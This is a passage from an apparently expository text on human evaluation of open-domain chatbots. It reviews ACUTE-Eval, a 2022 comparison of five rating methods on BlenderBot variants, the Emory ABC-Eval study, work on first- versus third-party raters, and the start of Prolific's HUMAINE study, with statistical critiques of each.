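One of the five methods was ACUTE-Eval, which Li and colleagues published in 2019. A worker sees two recorded conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a different partner. The chatbots' messages are in colour and the partners' are in grey, because the worker is judging only the chatbots. She picks one chatbot and, ideally, writes a short reason. Her first task is a test in which one conversation is between two people and the other involves a poor chatbot. If she prefers the poor chatbot, the researchers discard her answers.

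Li and colleagues analysed the answers with a binomial test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. As a check, they also had workers compare a chatbot with itself, and the answers split close to 50–50.

Li and colleagues chose their questions by testing 13 wordings on workers who all judged the same conversations, one pair for small talk and another for the knowledge questions. In each pair, a person was clearly a better partner than a repetitive chatbot. About 20 workers answered each wording, and the researchers kept the wordings with the most agreement. When asked who would be more interesting if one speaker had to be interesting and the other boring, 86.7% of workers gave the same answer. When asked which speaker was more boring to talk to, only 69.6% did. With about 20 answers to each wording, the standard error of that gap is about 13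 percentage points, so the gap may be due to chance.

High agreement also doesn't show that workers judged the quality named in the question. The person was better than the chatbot in nearly every way, so a worker who ignored the wording and picked the better conversation would have agreed with the majority each time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee workers understood a question as intended.

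Their comparison of the Wizard of Wikipedia chatbots gives better evidence that wording matters. When asked whom they would prefer for a long conversation, workers chose the retrieval chatbot with access to Wikipedia over the best chatbot that wrote its own replies 63% of the time, and the retrieval chatbot without access 64% of the time. When the question was about knowledge, they chose the one with access 70% of the time and the one without 54%. Workers also preferred human partners to the retrieval chatbot with access for a long conversation (62%), but did not find them more knowledgeable (47%).

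Li and colleagues also tried the method on *self-chats*, in which a chatbot plays both speakers. Self-chats cost almost nothing to produce, and the resulting ranking was mostly the same as with conversations with people. The exception was Hugging Face's chatbot from the ConvAI2 contest. It beat three of the six other chatbots in conversations with people but lost to all six in self-chats, because its own quickly deteriorated.

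Li and colleagues could compare their results for nine pairs of chatbots with earlier ratings of how engaging the chatbots were. The ratings differed significantly for five of the pairs. Workers making pairwise comparisons showed a significant preference in all nine pairs when they read self-chats, but in only three when they read conversations with people. Pairwise comparison, which the study recommended, is therefore not always more sensitive than rating.

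### Four versions of BlenderBot

For the 2022 comparison, the researchers used versions of BlenderBot 1, the successor to the 2020 chatbots. All four wrote their own replies:

- BlenderBot3B has 2.7 billion parameters. It learned from Reddit discussions and then from smaller collections of conversations, including the four in the 2020 study. Every reply must have at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).
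- BlenderBot3B-M0 is the same trained network without the minimum length, according to the settings on the project page for *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*.
- BlenderBot90M has only 90 million parameters but learned from the same smaller collections.
- Reddit3B is the large network before it learned from those collections.

The researchers compared BlenderBot3B with each of the other three chatbots. One pair differs in reply length, one in size and one in fine-tuning, which is the extra training on the smaller collections. The researchers chose similar chatbots so that the differences would be hard to detect.

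### The five methods

When a worker chatted with a bot, the first message was always "Hi!" and each side wrote six messages. The worker played a character described in two sentences. Under every method, the researchers asked whom the worker would prefer for a long conversation, who seemed more human, and who was more interesting.

| Method | What the worker does | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
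| Choosing replies | Chats, and picks one of two replies, one from each chatbot, at every turn | 231 per pair and question |
| Choosing conversations | Reads two conversations between a chatbot and a person, and picks a chatbot | 324 per pair and question |
| Choosing self-chats | Does the same with two self-chats | 324 per pair and question |
| Ticking replies | Chats with one chatbot and marks each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or none of these | 411 per chatbot |
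| End-of-chat rating | Rates that chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end of the same chat | 68 per chatbot |

(The researchers give one average, 324, for the two methods that use whole conversations.)

When workers choose replies, the conversation continues from the reply they picked, so both chatbots respond to the same history. The first method and the last two use first-party raters, while the second and third use third-party raters. This may partly explain any difference between the methods.

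To keep the pool of workers similar, the researchers removed the answers of anyone who wrote very short, repetitive or offensive messages while chatting from all five methods. They also limited each worker to one conversation per chatbot or, in the pairwise methods, one per pair and question.

### No method was best on every contrast

To put all five methods on one scale, the researchers turned the ticks and ratings into win rates. They repeatedly drew ratings of two chatbots at random and counted how often one chatbot's were higher. The table shows how often BlenderBot3B won:

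| Contrast and question | Choosing replies | Choosing conversations | Choosing self-chats | Ticking replies | End-of-chat rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Length: humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Length: interestingness | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Size: preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Size: humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
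| Size: interestingness | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning: preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning: humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning: interestingness | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

The effect of fine-tuning was clearest when workers chose between replies, the effect of length when they compared whole conversations, and the effect of size when they rated the chatbot at the end of a chat. Choosing between replies gave the highest win rates in the table, in the fine-tuning comparison, but did not separate the large chatbot from the small one on preference. Ticking replies was the only method that was never the clearest for any of the three differences.

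The 93% partly reflects how the researchers counted wins. They left out the first reply and awarded each conversation to whichever chatbot won more of the other five. BlenderBot3B won 82% of those replies on preference, and a chatbot that won each reply independently at that rate would win the majority of five about 96% of the time. The 82% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with the 66% to 71% from the whole-conversation methods, and it is still the highest.

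The researchers also chose this way of counting after seeing that it raised BlenderBot3B's win rates. They made the same kind of choice with the ticks, leaving out the first two replies. Methods that judge the whole conversation at once involve no such choices, so the table makes the reply-by-reply methods look somewhat better than they are.

The researchers dropped the first reply because a greeting is a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the conversation. BlenderBot3B won only 26% of first replies against BlenderBot90M on preference, probably because it was much less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello".

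### Why the best method might depend on the chatbots

The researchers offer an explanation for each contrast, and they present all three as hypotheses.

They suggest that a long reply looks long mainly next to a short one. If workers like longer replies, they will favour BlenderBot3B more when they see both. The workers' written reasons fit this. Typical words in the reasons for choosing BlenderBot3B's replies were "detailed" and "longer", and those for BlenderBot3B-M0 were "simple" and "short".

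The suggested explanation for fine-tuning is that Reddit3B's replies often don't follow from what the person has just said. The person chatting would easily notice this, especially with a sensible alternative beside the reply. Someone who reads the conversation later may miss it, and someone who rates Reddit3B alone has no other reply to compare. Workers who chose BlenderBot3B's replies often wrote words such as "follows" and "contradicts" in their reasons. But the researchers analysed written reasons only for this method, so they can't show that readers of whole conversations overlooked the same faults.

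For size, they suggest that small differences add up over a conversation and are hard to see in any one reply. This is the weakest of the three explanations because, if it were right, choosing between whole conversations should also work well, and that method reached only 56% on preference.

### A win rate of 60% that a simple test can't confirm

These are the average end-of-chat ratings behind the last column of that table:

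| Chatbot | Preference | Humanness | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot3B | 4.19 | 4.49 | 4.22 |
| BlenderBot3B-M0 | 4.02 | 4.22 | 3.76 |
| BlenderBot90M | 3.97 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Reddit3B | 3.30 | 3.50 | 3.30 |

On preference, BlenderBot3B leads BlenderBot90M by 0.22 points. Each chatbot has about 68 ratings, and the standard deviations were between 0.8 and 1.3. If we take 1 as a typical value,

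standard error of the gap = √(1² ÷ 68 + 1² ÷ 68) ≈ 0.17

The two-sample test then requires a gap of at least 0.34, so the two chatbots are statistically tied. The confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.12 to 0.56. Even with the smallest standard deviation in the study, 0.8, the gap would have to be at least 0.27 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.22, a study of this size has about a 25% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to the usual 80% would take about 325 ratings per chatbot, according to the power formula from the eight-chatbot comparison.

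The 60% win rate is calculated from these same ratings, so it is no stronger evidence than they are. A higher win rate can also be weaker evidence than a lower one if it is based on fewer answers. Choosing conversations gave only 56% for the same contrast and question, but that result would narrowly pass a binomial test if it is based on the average of 324 answers.

The end-of-chat ratings did better on the other two questions. The humanness gap of 0.55 is clearly significant. The interestingness gap of 0.39 is significant if the standard deviation is 1, but not if it is 1.3. So the claim that end-of-chat ratings are best for detecting differences in model size depends mostly on the humanness question.

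### Hours of work

The methods also took different amounts of crowdworkers' time. For each pair and question, the pairwise methods took 5.73 hours for choosing replies and 6.03 for choosing between conversations. For three pairs and three questions, that is 52 and 54 hours. The ticks and end-of-chat ratings together took 4.39 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions at once, so all four chatbots took about 18 hours.

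The researchers estimated how many hours each method would need to reach a significant result, and report that the estimates roughly follow the win rates. We can get a sense of the amounts from the published averages. Six hours for 324 choices between conversations is 67 seconds per choice. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a true win rate of 66% requires about 74 choices, or 1.4 hours. The same calculation for the preference question gives these rough figures:

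| Contrast | Choosing replies | Choosing self-chats | End-of-chat rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 70 hours |
| Size | over 100 hours | 15 hours | 40 hours |
| Fine-tuning | 30 minutes | 1.4 hours | 3 hours |

These figures exclude worker training time and rest on the assumption that the study's win rates and gaps are the true ones. That assumption is shaky for the size comparison, where the observed differences were small. The figures for choosing replies also rest on the assumption that several choices by one worker are independent, so they understate the time that method takes.

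The table still shows that the choice of method can matter far more than a modest increase in the budget. With the preference question, end-of-chat ratings would take many hours to detect any of the three differences. They look better for humanness, where detecting the larger gap between BlenderBot3B and BlenderBot90M would take about 7 hours, compared with about 15 for self-chats. Those 7 hours would also produce answers to the other two questions.

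A team that doesn't know how its chatbots differ could combine methods. The researchers mixed one answer from choosing replies with every five from choosing self-chats. On preference, the mixture had win rates of 80% for length, 54% for size and 69% for fine-tuning. The mixture kept most of the strength of self-chats on length but gained only three points on fine-tuning. Averaging each worker's ticks with her end-of-chat rating reached significance slightly sooner than using the rating alone, provided the rating counted five or ten times as much as the ticks.

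### Whether the question made a difference

When workers chose replies, asking about preference, humanness or interestingness mostly didn't change the winner or the margin, though it sometimes should if raters can tell these qualities apart. Over all six replies, BlenderBot3B won 63%, 63% and 68% on the three questions in the length contrast, and 48%, 51% and 49% in the size contrast. The one noticeable difference was in the fine-tuning contrast, where it won 80% on preference and 81% on humanness but 71% on interestingness.

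The researchers don't know why. Workers may have interpreted the questions in much the same way, or the chatbot that gave the more human reply may usually have given the more interesting one too. Win rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Pairwise judgements can differ by question, at least when workers first read whole conversations between chatbots and people. In one case, these workers preferred BlenderBot3B to Reddit3B for a long conversation 70% of the time, but found it more human only 54% of the time. With around 300 answers to each question, a gap of 16 points is very unlikely to be chance.

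The ticks varied more:

| Chatbot | Replies ticked as engaging | As human-like | As interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot3B | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| BlenderBot3B-M0 | 71% | 67% | 35% |
| BlenderBot90M | 65% | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit3B | 55% | 56% | 39% |

Workers ticked "interesting" much less often than the other two labels. The researchers suggest that seeing the three questions side by side helps workers distinguish between them. In the pairwise methods, each worker answered only one question per conversation.

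The lower percentages alone aren't good evidence for this. They may only mean that "interesting" is a harder standard to meet. A pairwise comparison can't show whether one standard is harder than another, because the two chatbots' win rates add up to 100% whatever the question.

The differences between chatbots are more convincing evidence that raters distinguished the questions. BlenderBot3B-M0, whose replies could be short, got as many ticks for "engaging" as BlenderBot3B, but nine points fewer for "interesting". If a halo effect had been strong enough to merge the questions, the two chatbots would have been level on both. The end-of-chat ratings provide weaker evidence. BlenderBot3B-M0 is ahead of BlenderBot90M on humanness and slightly behind on interestingness, but neither gap is significant.

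In the PersonaChat study, a chatbot that used rarer words was judged more interesting only in side-by-side comparisons, perhaps because raters scored the conversation while readers judged the speaker. In the 2022 study, both groups judged the speaker, yet the side-by-side method still separated the chatbots more in the length contrast (85% against 65%). If the two cases are alike, the difference in wording can't fully explain the PersonaChat result.

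### Later replies and different days

Workers ticked each reply and then rated the whole conversation, so the researchers could check which replies mattered most for the final rating. They first averaged the answers to the three questions to reduce noise. Then they used a *regression*, which estimates how much a tick on each reply adds to the final rating when the other ticks stay the same. Ticks on later replies generally added more.

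They interpret this as a possible *recency effect*, the tendency to give the latest information more weight. Psychologists have found that this effect is stronger when people judge immediately, as these workers did. If they are right, two equally good chatbots could get different ratings because one made its mistake in the second reply and the other in the sixth.

But late ticks may also predict the rating better because a worker has formed an opinion of the chatbot by the sixth reply, and that opinion may influence both her tick and the rating she gives moments later. To separate these explanations, researchers could show different workers the same replies in different orders, as far as the conversation allows.

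Scores also depended heavily on the day of collection. The researchers suspect that different workers were available on different days, even though they collected all answers on weekdays during working hours in the eastern United States. For the ticks and end-of-chat ratings, they therefore ran all four chatbots at the same time. Pairwise comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem because each worker judges both chatbots in one sitting.

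To check how repeatable each method was, the researchers divided the answers into blocks of 45 minutes' work and calculated BlenderBot3B's win rate in each block. When raters chose between self-chats, the standard deviation between blocks was 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the contrast. For end-of-chat ratings it was 14 to 16 points, which the researchers consider a weakness of that method.

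Much of this difference comes from the number of answers in a block. In 45 minutes, workers can make about 40 choices between conversations but give only about 12 end-of-chat ratings. With 40 choices, a win rate near 50% would have a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone. The majority count behind the 93% turns five choices into one result, which made it even less stable on two of the three contrasts (the standard deviations were 18, 24 and 13 points).

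### Three pairs and a presumed winner

The researchers assumed that BlenderBot3B was the best of the four chatbots, and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. Earlier results supported this assumption, but the researchers also note that BlenderBot3B had not significantly beaten BlenderBot90M in earlier comparisons of self-chats. If the two are about equally good, the method that produced the 49% result on preference was the most accurate.

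A method can also produce high win rates by exaggerating a difference. Workers who saw conversations or self-chats side by side preferred the chatbot with the longer replies 77% to 82% of the time. When each worker chatted with only one of the two chatbots and rated it, the preference ratings were almost the same, at 4.19 and 4.02. Real users normally talk to one chatbot at a time, so these ratings may be closer to how they would feel. The side-by-side result is still useful for choosing between the two, but an 82% win rate doesn't mean that users would be much happier with the winner.

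Each contrast is also tested with only one pair of chatbots. Reddit3B and BlenderBot3B differ in fine-tuning but also in how sensible their replies are, and a pair with a milder difference in training might give a different result. A single pair can't show whether choosing replies is good for detecting fine-tuning in general or only replies that make no sense. The researchers say that testing their advice properly would take many more pairs.

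*Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023), a later study from Amazon, casts doubt on part of that advice. The Amazon researchers compared four chatbots based on the language model GPT-2 without assuming which was best. They object that the 2022 team presumed the ranking and, by their account, kept collecting conversations until the results were significant, which doesn't guarantee adequate statistical power. The Amazon team instead calculated beforehand how many replies each method needed to detect a ten-point difference in win rate.

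Making workers pick one of two replies required 196 replies, while letting them approve both or neither required 667. The forced choice is cheaper, but Liu and colleagues warn that it can exaggerate the difference between similar chatbots, since workers must choose even when both replies are equally good or bad.

Their results agree with the 2022 study that judging the replies of one chatbot at a time is the least sensitive approach, but differ from it on the effect of chatbot size. Workers comparing replies from two of their chatbots, which had the same fine-tuning and differed only in size, favoured the larger one by 12 to 22 percentage points, a significant difference under all three versions of the method. In the 2022 study, comparing replies had not detected a preference between the large chatbot and the small one. Researchers therefore cannot predict which method will detect a difference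 between two chatbots just from knowing that they differ in size.

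## Which axes predict overall quality: the Emory study of 400 conversations

Two chatbots can differ clearly on an axis that matters little to the people who talk to them. To find out which axes matter, researchers have to relate each one to overall quality. In the 2020 study, the same people rated the axes and overall quality, so a halo effect could have affected the ratings. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) of Emory University had one person chat with the chatbot and rate the overall quality, and another read the conversation and rate everything else.

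### Four chatbots and 40 labels

The researchers chose chatbots with different strengths:

- Blender2 is the successor to BlenderBot 1. They used it without its internet search, which made it too slow.
- Blender-Decode writes several candidate replies and picks the one that least contradicts the conversation so far.
- BART-FiD-RAG looks up relevant text before it replies.
- Emora, from the Alexa Prize, uses replies that its makers wrote almost entirely by hand.

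Two other candidates failed a trial in which students rated overall quality from 1 to 5. DukeNet, built for knowledge, averaged 1.9, and CEM, built for empathy, averaged 1.1. CEM had learned to give a sympathetic reply to a single situation. In one published conversation, it kept reassuring a user who had said he wasn't worried, and it answered "I am sure you will do great!" when he asked what it did for work.

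For the main study, 46 students held 400 conversations, 100 with each chatbot. The conversations averaged 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot. In each session, a student talked to two chatbots, rated both on the eight axes that Finch and Choi had proposed in 2020, and then picked the better one on each axis or said they couldn't tell.

Crowdworkers from an annotation company, SurgeHQ, then read the conversations and judged them by four methods:

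| Method | What the reader does | Labels | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation rating | Rates the conversation from 1 to 5 on each axis | 8 | 2.8 minutes |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two conversations on each axis, or neither | 8 | 4.4 minutes per pair |
| Reply rating | Rates every chatbot reply from 1 to 5 on each axis | 8 | 19.9 minutes |
| ABC-Eval | Marks whether each reply shows a particular behaviour | 16 | 25.6 minutes |

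The researchers developed their own method, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation). A reader answers yes or no to whether a reply shows understanding of someone's emotions and reacts appropriately, instead of rating its empathy from 1 to 5. A chatbot's score is the percentage of its replies that get a yes. Some labels record mistakes, such as self-contradiction. In another published conversation, Blender2 says it hasn't been to church in a long time, then says it has probably never been to a service. Two labels record when the chatbot talks about its life or its preferences, which is much the same thing the Personal axis of 2020 measured.

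In a first trial, people had to keep many labels in mind at once and agreement was poor (an alpha of 0.18), so the researchers split the 16 labels into eight small tasks. Before each task, readers labelled three practice conversations and saw explanations of their mistakes. To continue, they had to make no more than one or two mistakes on the third.

Readers agreed more on most of the yes-or-no labels than on the ratings or comparisons. They agreed most on changes of topic, factual errors, correct facts and talk about the chatbot's life. These are fairly easy to spot, but they weren't what students cared about most.

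### Predicting one person's score from another's labels

To test whether an axis matters, Finch and colleagues measured its *predictive validity*, which is how well it predicts overall quality. For lack of empathy, for instance, they took the percentage of replies in each conversation that a reader had marked as misjudging someone's feelings. They then fitted the straight line that best predicted the student's quality score from that percentage. The result is the share of variance explained:

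variance explained = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors ÷ variance of the scores)

If the students' scores have a variance of 1.0 and the prediction errors have a variance of 0.9, the label explains 10% of the variance in the scores. With a single label, this share is the square of the correlation, so the correlation is about 0.32.

They also tried to predict which of two conversations a student had preferred from the difference between the conversations' labels. Comparing ratings by the same student removes the effect of some students being stricter than others. This analysis used the 184 pairs in which the student had a preference.

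Different people assigned the labels and the scores, so one person's general impression could not have produced the correlation, though an impression they shared could have. If a chatbot was funny, for example, the student might have given it a 5 and the reader might have been more likely to label its replies empathetic. Precise yes-or-no definitions should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

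Empathy, relevance and consistency all predicted quality. Finch (2024) describes the same data in *Enriching Open-Domain Dialogue Models with Predictive Social Commonsense* and names two kinds of mistake as among the strongest predictors: common-sense errors, such as a remark that a goldfish went for a walk, and contradicting or misremembering what the user said. Correct facts, talk about the chatbot's own life or preferences, follow-up questions and remarks, and changes of topic were weak predictors, as were ratings of grammar and informativeness.

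The two studies measured knowledge differently, which may explain why the result for facts was weak in the Emory study while knowledge ratings followed overall quality closely in the 2020 study. The 2020 raters gave an impression of how knowledgeable the chatbot was, which could include how much they had enjoyed the chat. The Emory readers marked each reply that used a fact correctly. A chatbot can state many facts without improving the conversation, as the one that lectured a man about ancient Greek showers did.

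The best single labels explained only about 10% of the variance in the students' overall quality scores. Much of a student's score depends on personal taste, which a reader can't know. If we treat the alpha of 0.23 between students and readers on overall quality as a correlation, a reader's overall rating would explain about 5%. A good label for one behaviour may therefore predict a user's opinion better than another person's overall rating does.

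The results don't prove that empathy or common sense caused the higher scores. The analysis pooled all four chatbots, so if students preferred one of them for any reason, anything it did more often than the others would predict quality. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change one behaviour at a time, as in the PersonaChat study.

### Which labels add something new

A label can predict quality well and still be redundant if another label provides the same information. Finch and colleagues therefore also tested *incremental validity*, which is how much a label improves a prediction based on the other labels. They started with a model that used all 16 labels, repeatedly removed the label whose loss hurt the prediction least, and ranked the last remaining label first.

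The table gives these ranks for both versions of overall quality. It also shows how many of the six possible pairs of the four chatbots each label separated at the 5% level.

| What the reader marked in a reply | Rank for the 1 to 5 score | Rank for the choice between two conversations | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks empathy | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Repeats earlier information | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Contradicts itself | 3 | 2 | 5 |
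| Is irrelevant | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Shows empathy | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Makes a common-sense error | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Ignores the user | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Uses a fact correctly | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Follows up on the last message | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Contradicts or misremembers the user | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| Is hard to understand | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| States a preference | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Gets a fact wrong | 13 | 3 | 6 |
| Changes the topic | 14 | 14 | 5 |
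| Talks about its own life | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Is insulting or vulgar | 16 | 15 | 0 |

Contradicting the user is a strong predictor on its own but ranks only 10th and 16th here. Finch notes that contradictions often reveal common-sense errors too, so the label may add little once the model includes the others.

Repetition, self-contradiction and lack of empathy have similar positions in the two rankings, but many of the other labels have very different ones. These differences are hard to interpret because, once the most useful labels are in the model, a label's rank can depend on tiny differences in fit.

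The factual error measure is the hardest to interpret, since it ranks 13th as a predictor of the score but third as a predictor of the choice. One published version of *Don't Forget Your ABC's* describes the knowledge measures as poor predictors overall, while another lists factual errors among the mistakes with a strong effect. It is safer to conclude that stating correct facts did little for quality than that getting facts wrong did no harm.

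Together, the ABC-Eval labels explained up to about 25% of the variance in overall quality, more than any of the other three methods. Part of this advantage comes from ABC-Eval having 16 labels, while each of the other methods had seven axes besides overall quality. With 400 scores, 16 labels filled in at random would appear to explain about 4% of the variance, and seven about 2%. The researchers used a measure that adjusts for this when deciding which labels to remove.

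The whole-conversation ratings overlapped much more. Once a few were in the model, the others added little, even though names such as consistency and proactivity suggest different qualities. Finch and colleagues conclude that these ratings are better for measuring overall quality than for measuring separate axes. They recommend collecting a quick overall rating and adding whichever yes-or-no labels fit the study's purpose.

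The Emory researchers kept nine of the 16 labels, which cut the median labeling time from 25.6 to 15.2 minutes per conversation. The seven labels they dropped include the one for correct facts and both labels for talk about the chatbot itself.

### Six pairs against one

Factual-error labels separated all six pairs of chatbots, while whole-conversation ratings of overall quality separated only one. A label that separates chatbots shows that they differ in some behaviour, but users may not care about that behaviour. Labels for correct facts, follow-ups and changes of topic each separated five pairs, yet all three predicted quality poorly. Common-sense errors predicted quality well but separated only two pairs. All four chatbots made these errors in roughly 10 to 20% of replies, so a student would typically see two or three per conversation with any of them.

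Across the labels, sensitivity was almost unrelated to importance. The seven labels that best predicted the quality score separated 3.1 pairs on average, and the other nine separated 3.4.

The six-to-one result also depends on how the researchers tested for differences. To match the comparisons, they used only 32 conversations per chatbot. A whole-conversation rating gives 32 numbers per chatbot, while a yes-or-no label gives about 480, one for each reply. The researchers compared the percentages with a standard test for proportions, which assumes that the replies are independent. They don't mention any correction for replies from the same conversation.

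Suppose one chatbot gets a fact wrong in 5 of its 480 replies and another in 14. The difference is significant under the test, but the second chatbot may have made most of its errors in two or three conversations by repeating the same false claim. A single reader also labels each whole conversation, so a reader who defines errors broadly can affect the labels on 15 replies.

We can estimate the damage with the earlier formula for several ratings from one person, √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is now the 15 replies in a conversation and r is the correlation between them. The study doesn't report r, so the table shows a few possibilities:

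| Correlation between replies in a conversation | False alarms at the 5% level | False alarms at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 19% |

Even a weak correlation would make the labels look much more sensitive than they are. If r is 0.05, the study's 1% level is really a 5% level. At the study's 1% level, the labels for factual errors separated four pairs, and the ratings of whole-conversation quality still separated one. The labels for factual errors are probably more sensitive, but by less than the ratio of six to one suggests.

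Yes-or-no labels as a group were about as sensitive as reply ratings. At the 5% level, the 16 labels detected 53 of 96 possible differences (55%), and the eight reply ratings detected 26 of 48 (54%). Whole-conversation ratings detected 38% and comparisons 13%. The labels' advantage over whole-conversation ratings may come mostly from judging every reply. It is unclear whether the tests on reply ratings also counted each reply separately.

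The poor result for comparisons surprised the researchers, but 32 pairs of conversations is a very small sample. One chatbot has to win 23 of the 32 (72%) to pass the test, and answers of "neither" make this harder. The 2022 comparison of five methods had about ten times as many answers for each pair and question.

Using the same number of conversations for every method also ignores cost. Readers received $1.96 per conversation for labelling facts and factual errors, but only $0.60 for rating it on all eight axes. The money needed to label 32 conversations would therefore pay for rating about 104. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the larger sample would reduce the gap needed for significance from 0.50 points to about 0.27.

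Finch and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Four chatbots are too few to be sure the results apply to others, and some behaviours may have looked hard to measure only because these four happened to be alike. All the readers came from one company. The researchers had also tried students, but too few took part, and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, but few passed the training. Even with all 100 whole-conversation ratings per chatbot, they had 80% power to detect only gaps of at least 0.4 standard deviations.

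The age of the chatbots, which the researchers selected in 2021, may matter more today. A type of mistake can predict quality only if it is more common in some conversations than in others. If a newer chatbot almost never contradicts itself, self-contradiction can't explain why people prefer some of its conversations, even if they would strongly dislike a contradiction when it happened.

Labelling every reply takes so long that researchers soon looked for a faster substitute. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 apply the nine labels to 108 of the conversations. It often did better than programs built to detect a single behaviour but worse than people. That model is long out of date, so we can't infer from the result how well a current one would do. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) surveys some later methods that use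 language models both to hold conversations and to judge them.

### Whether it matters who rates

The Emory team's 2023 follow-up, in which four groups of people judged these same conversations, lets us check how much taking part changes a person's judgement. If it changes a lot, a reader should agree with another reader much better than with the student who chatted. These are the alphas for whole-conversation ratings:

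| Axis | Two readers | A reader and the student who chatted |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Consistency | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Overall quality | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emotional understanding | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Engagingness | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Proactivity | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Grammaticality | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Readers agreed with the student on emotional understanding almost as well as they agreed with each other, although we might expect the biggest difference there. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences between individual raters, rather than from whether they took part in the conversation.

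Whether the rater had taken part in the conversation mattered more for informativeness and consistency. Finch and colleagues suggest that outside readers are better at judging these more factual axes because they are less emotionally involved. A reader can also search the transcript for contradictions that a student would have to notice while chatting.

The researchers compared how large each group found the gaps between chatbots. They divided each gap by the standard deviation of the ratings to get an *effect size*, then averaged the differences between two groups' effect sizes over all six pairs of chatbots. Among the groups other than the chatbot developers, the average difference for ratings rarely exceeded 0.2. With 100 conversations per chatbot, sampling noise alone could produce a difference of up to about 0.16, so these groups may not have disagreed about the chatbots.

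The developers' ratings differed from the other groups' by more than 0.4 on many axes. The developers rated only 177 conversations, but noise from the smaller sample would explain a difference of at most about 0.2. The rest could reflect their expertise or the personal tastes of these three people. The researchers advise against using developers to find out what ordinary users would think.

Comparisons were less stable than ratings when a different group of people judged the conversations, which is one reason the researchers recommend ratings. This is some evidence against the idea that comparisons are more reliable because they cancel out differences in how strict the judges are. Two groups may each be consistent in their preferences and still disagree with each other. But the study used different kinds of effect size for ratings and for the proportion of comparisons won, so the two can't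 be compared exactly.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, are much more critical of third-party raters. They used 1,920 conversations with four chatbots, Blender, MIME, MEED and Plain. The people who chatted each acted out an assigned emotional situation. Half of the situations were positive and half were negative. The same people then rated politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and making sense, and gave an overall score on a 3-point scale. In 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to read and rate the same conversations.

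The people who had chatted gave overall ratings that depended on the chatbot, on whether the situation was positive or negative, and on the combination of the two. The readers' ratings showed only the effect of the chatbot, and mainly separated one chatbot from the rest. For single conversations, the correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.32. When the scores were averaged by chatbot and type of situation, the correlation rose to 0.97, but the correlation between the two rank orders was only 0.61. So the readers could tell a clearly bad chatbot from a good one but often got the order of similar ones wrong.

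Svikhnushina and Pu also gave the transcripts to GPT-4, with detailed instructions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with those of the people who had chatted. GPT-4 was a third party too, but its scores explained about 35% of the variance in the chatters' scores, compared with about 10% for the human readers' scores. The transcripts must therefore have contained a lot of information that the human readers didn't use, which points to a different explanation for their weak agreement with the chatters from the one Svikhnushina and Pu give. They conclude that reading a conversation misses much of what it is like to take part in one, and that researchers should favour first-party ratings.

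Those readers may have been careless or poorly prepared. Alpha among them was between 0.05 and 0.11, even after the researchers rejected a quarter of the submitted work. The SurgeHQ readers, whom the company picked for good work on earlier projects, reached 0.29 on overall quality. A study that trained first-party and third-party raters the same way would separate the effect of taking part from the effect of careful work. It would also help if the people chatting talked about their own lives. In Svikhnushina and Pu's data they acted out someone else's situation, so even the first-party raters had to imagine whether that person would have felt understood.

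## Twenty-eight language models compared on five questions: the HUMAINE study

In the Emory study, pairwise comparison separated few chatbots, partly because each pair had only 32 comparisons. Prolific, a firm that sells access to research participants, has since run a far larger study called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the US and UK made nearly 24,000 comparisons among 28 large language models that were current in 2025. In each comparison, they judged two chatbots on four axes and then picked an overall winner, with ties allowed on all five questions.

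### How 30 ratings became four axes

Petrova and colleagues ran a pilot study to decide which axes to use. They recruited a sample of 514 people that matched the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or choosing gifts, with a different chatbot for each task. Participants rated the experience on 30 qualities, some broad, such as helpfulness, and others narrow, such as tone.

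The researchers then used *factor analysis* to look for a few underlying qualities, called factors, that could explain why many ratings rise and fall together. They expected five factors: task effectiveness, communication, reasoning, adaptiveness and trust. But some of the estimated correlations between factors were above 1, including 1.006 for task effectiveness and reasoning.

No true correlation can be above 1, but this kind of estimate can be, because the method corrects for noise. Random noise in two scores makes them correlate less than the qualities behind them do. In a simplified form, the correction is

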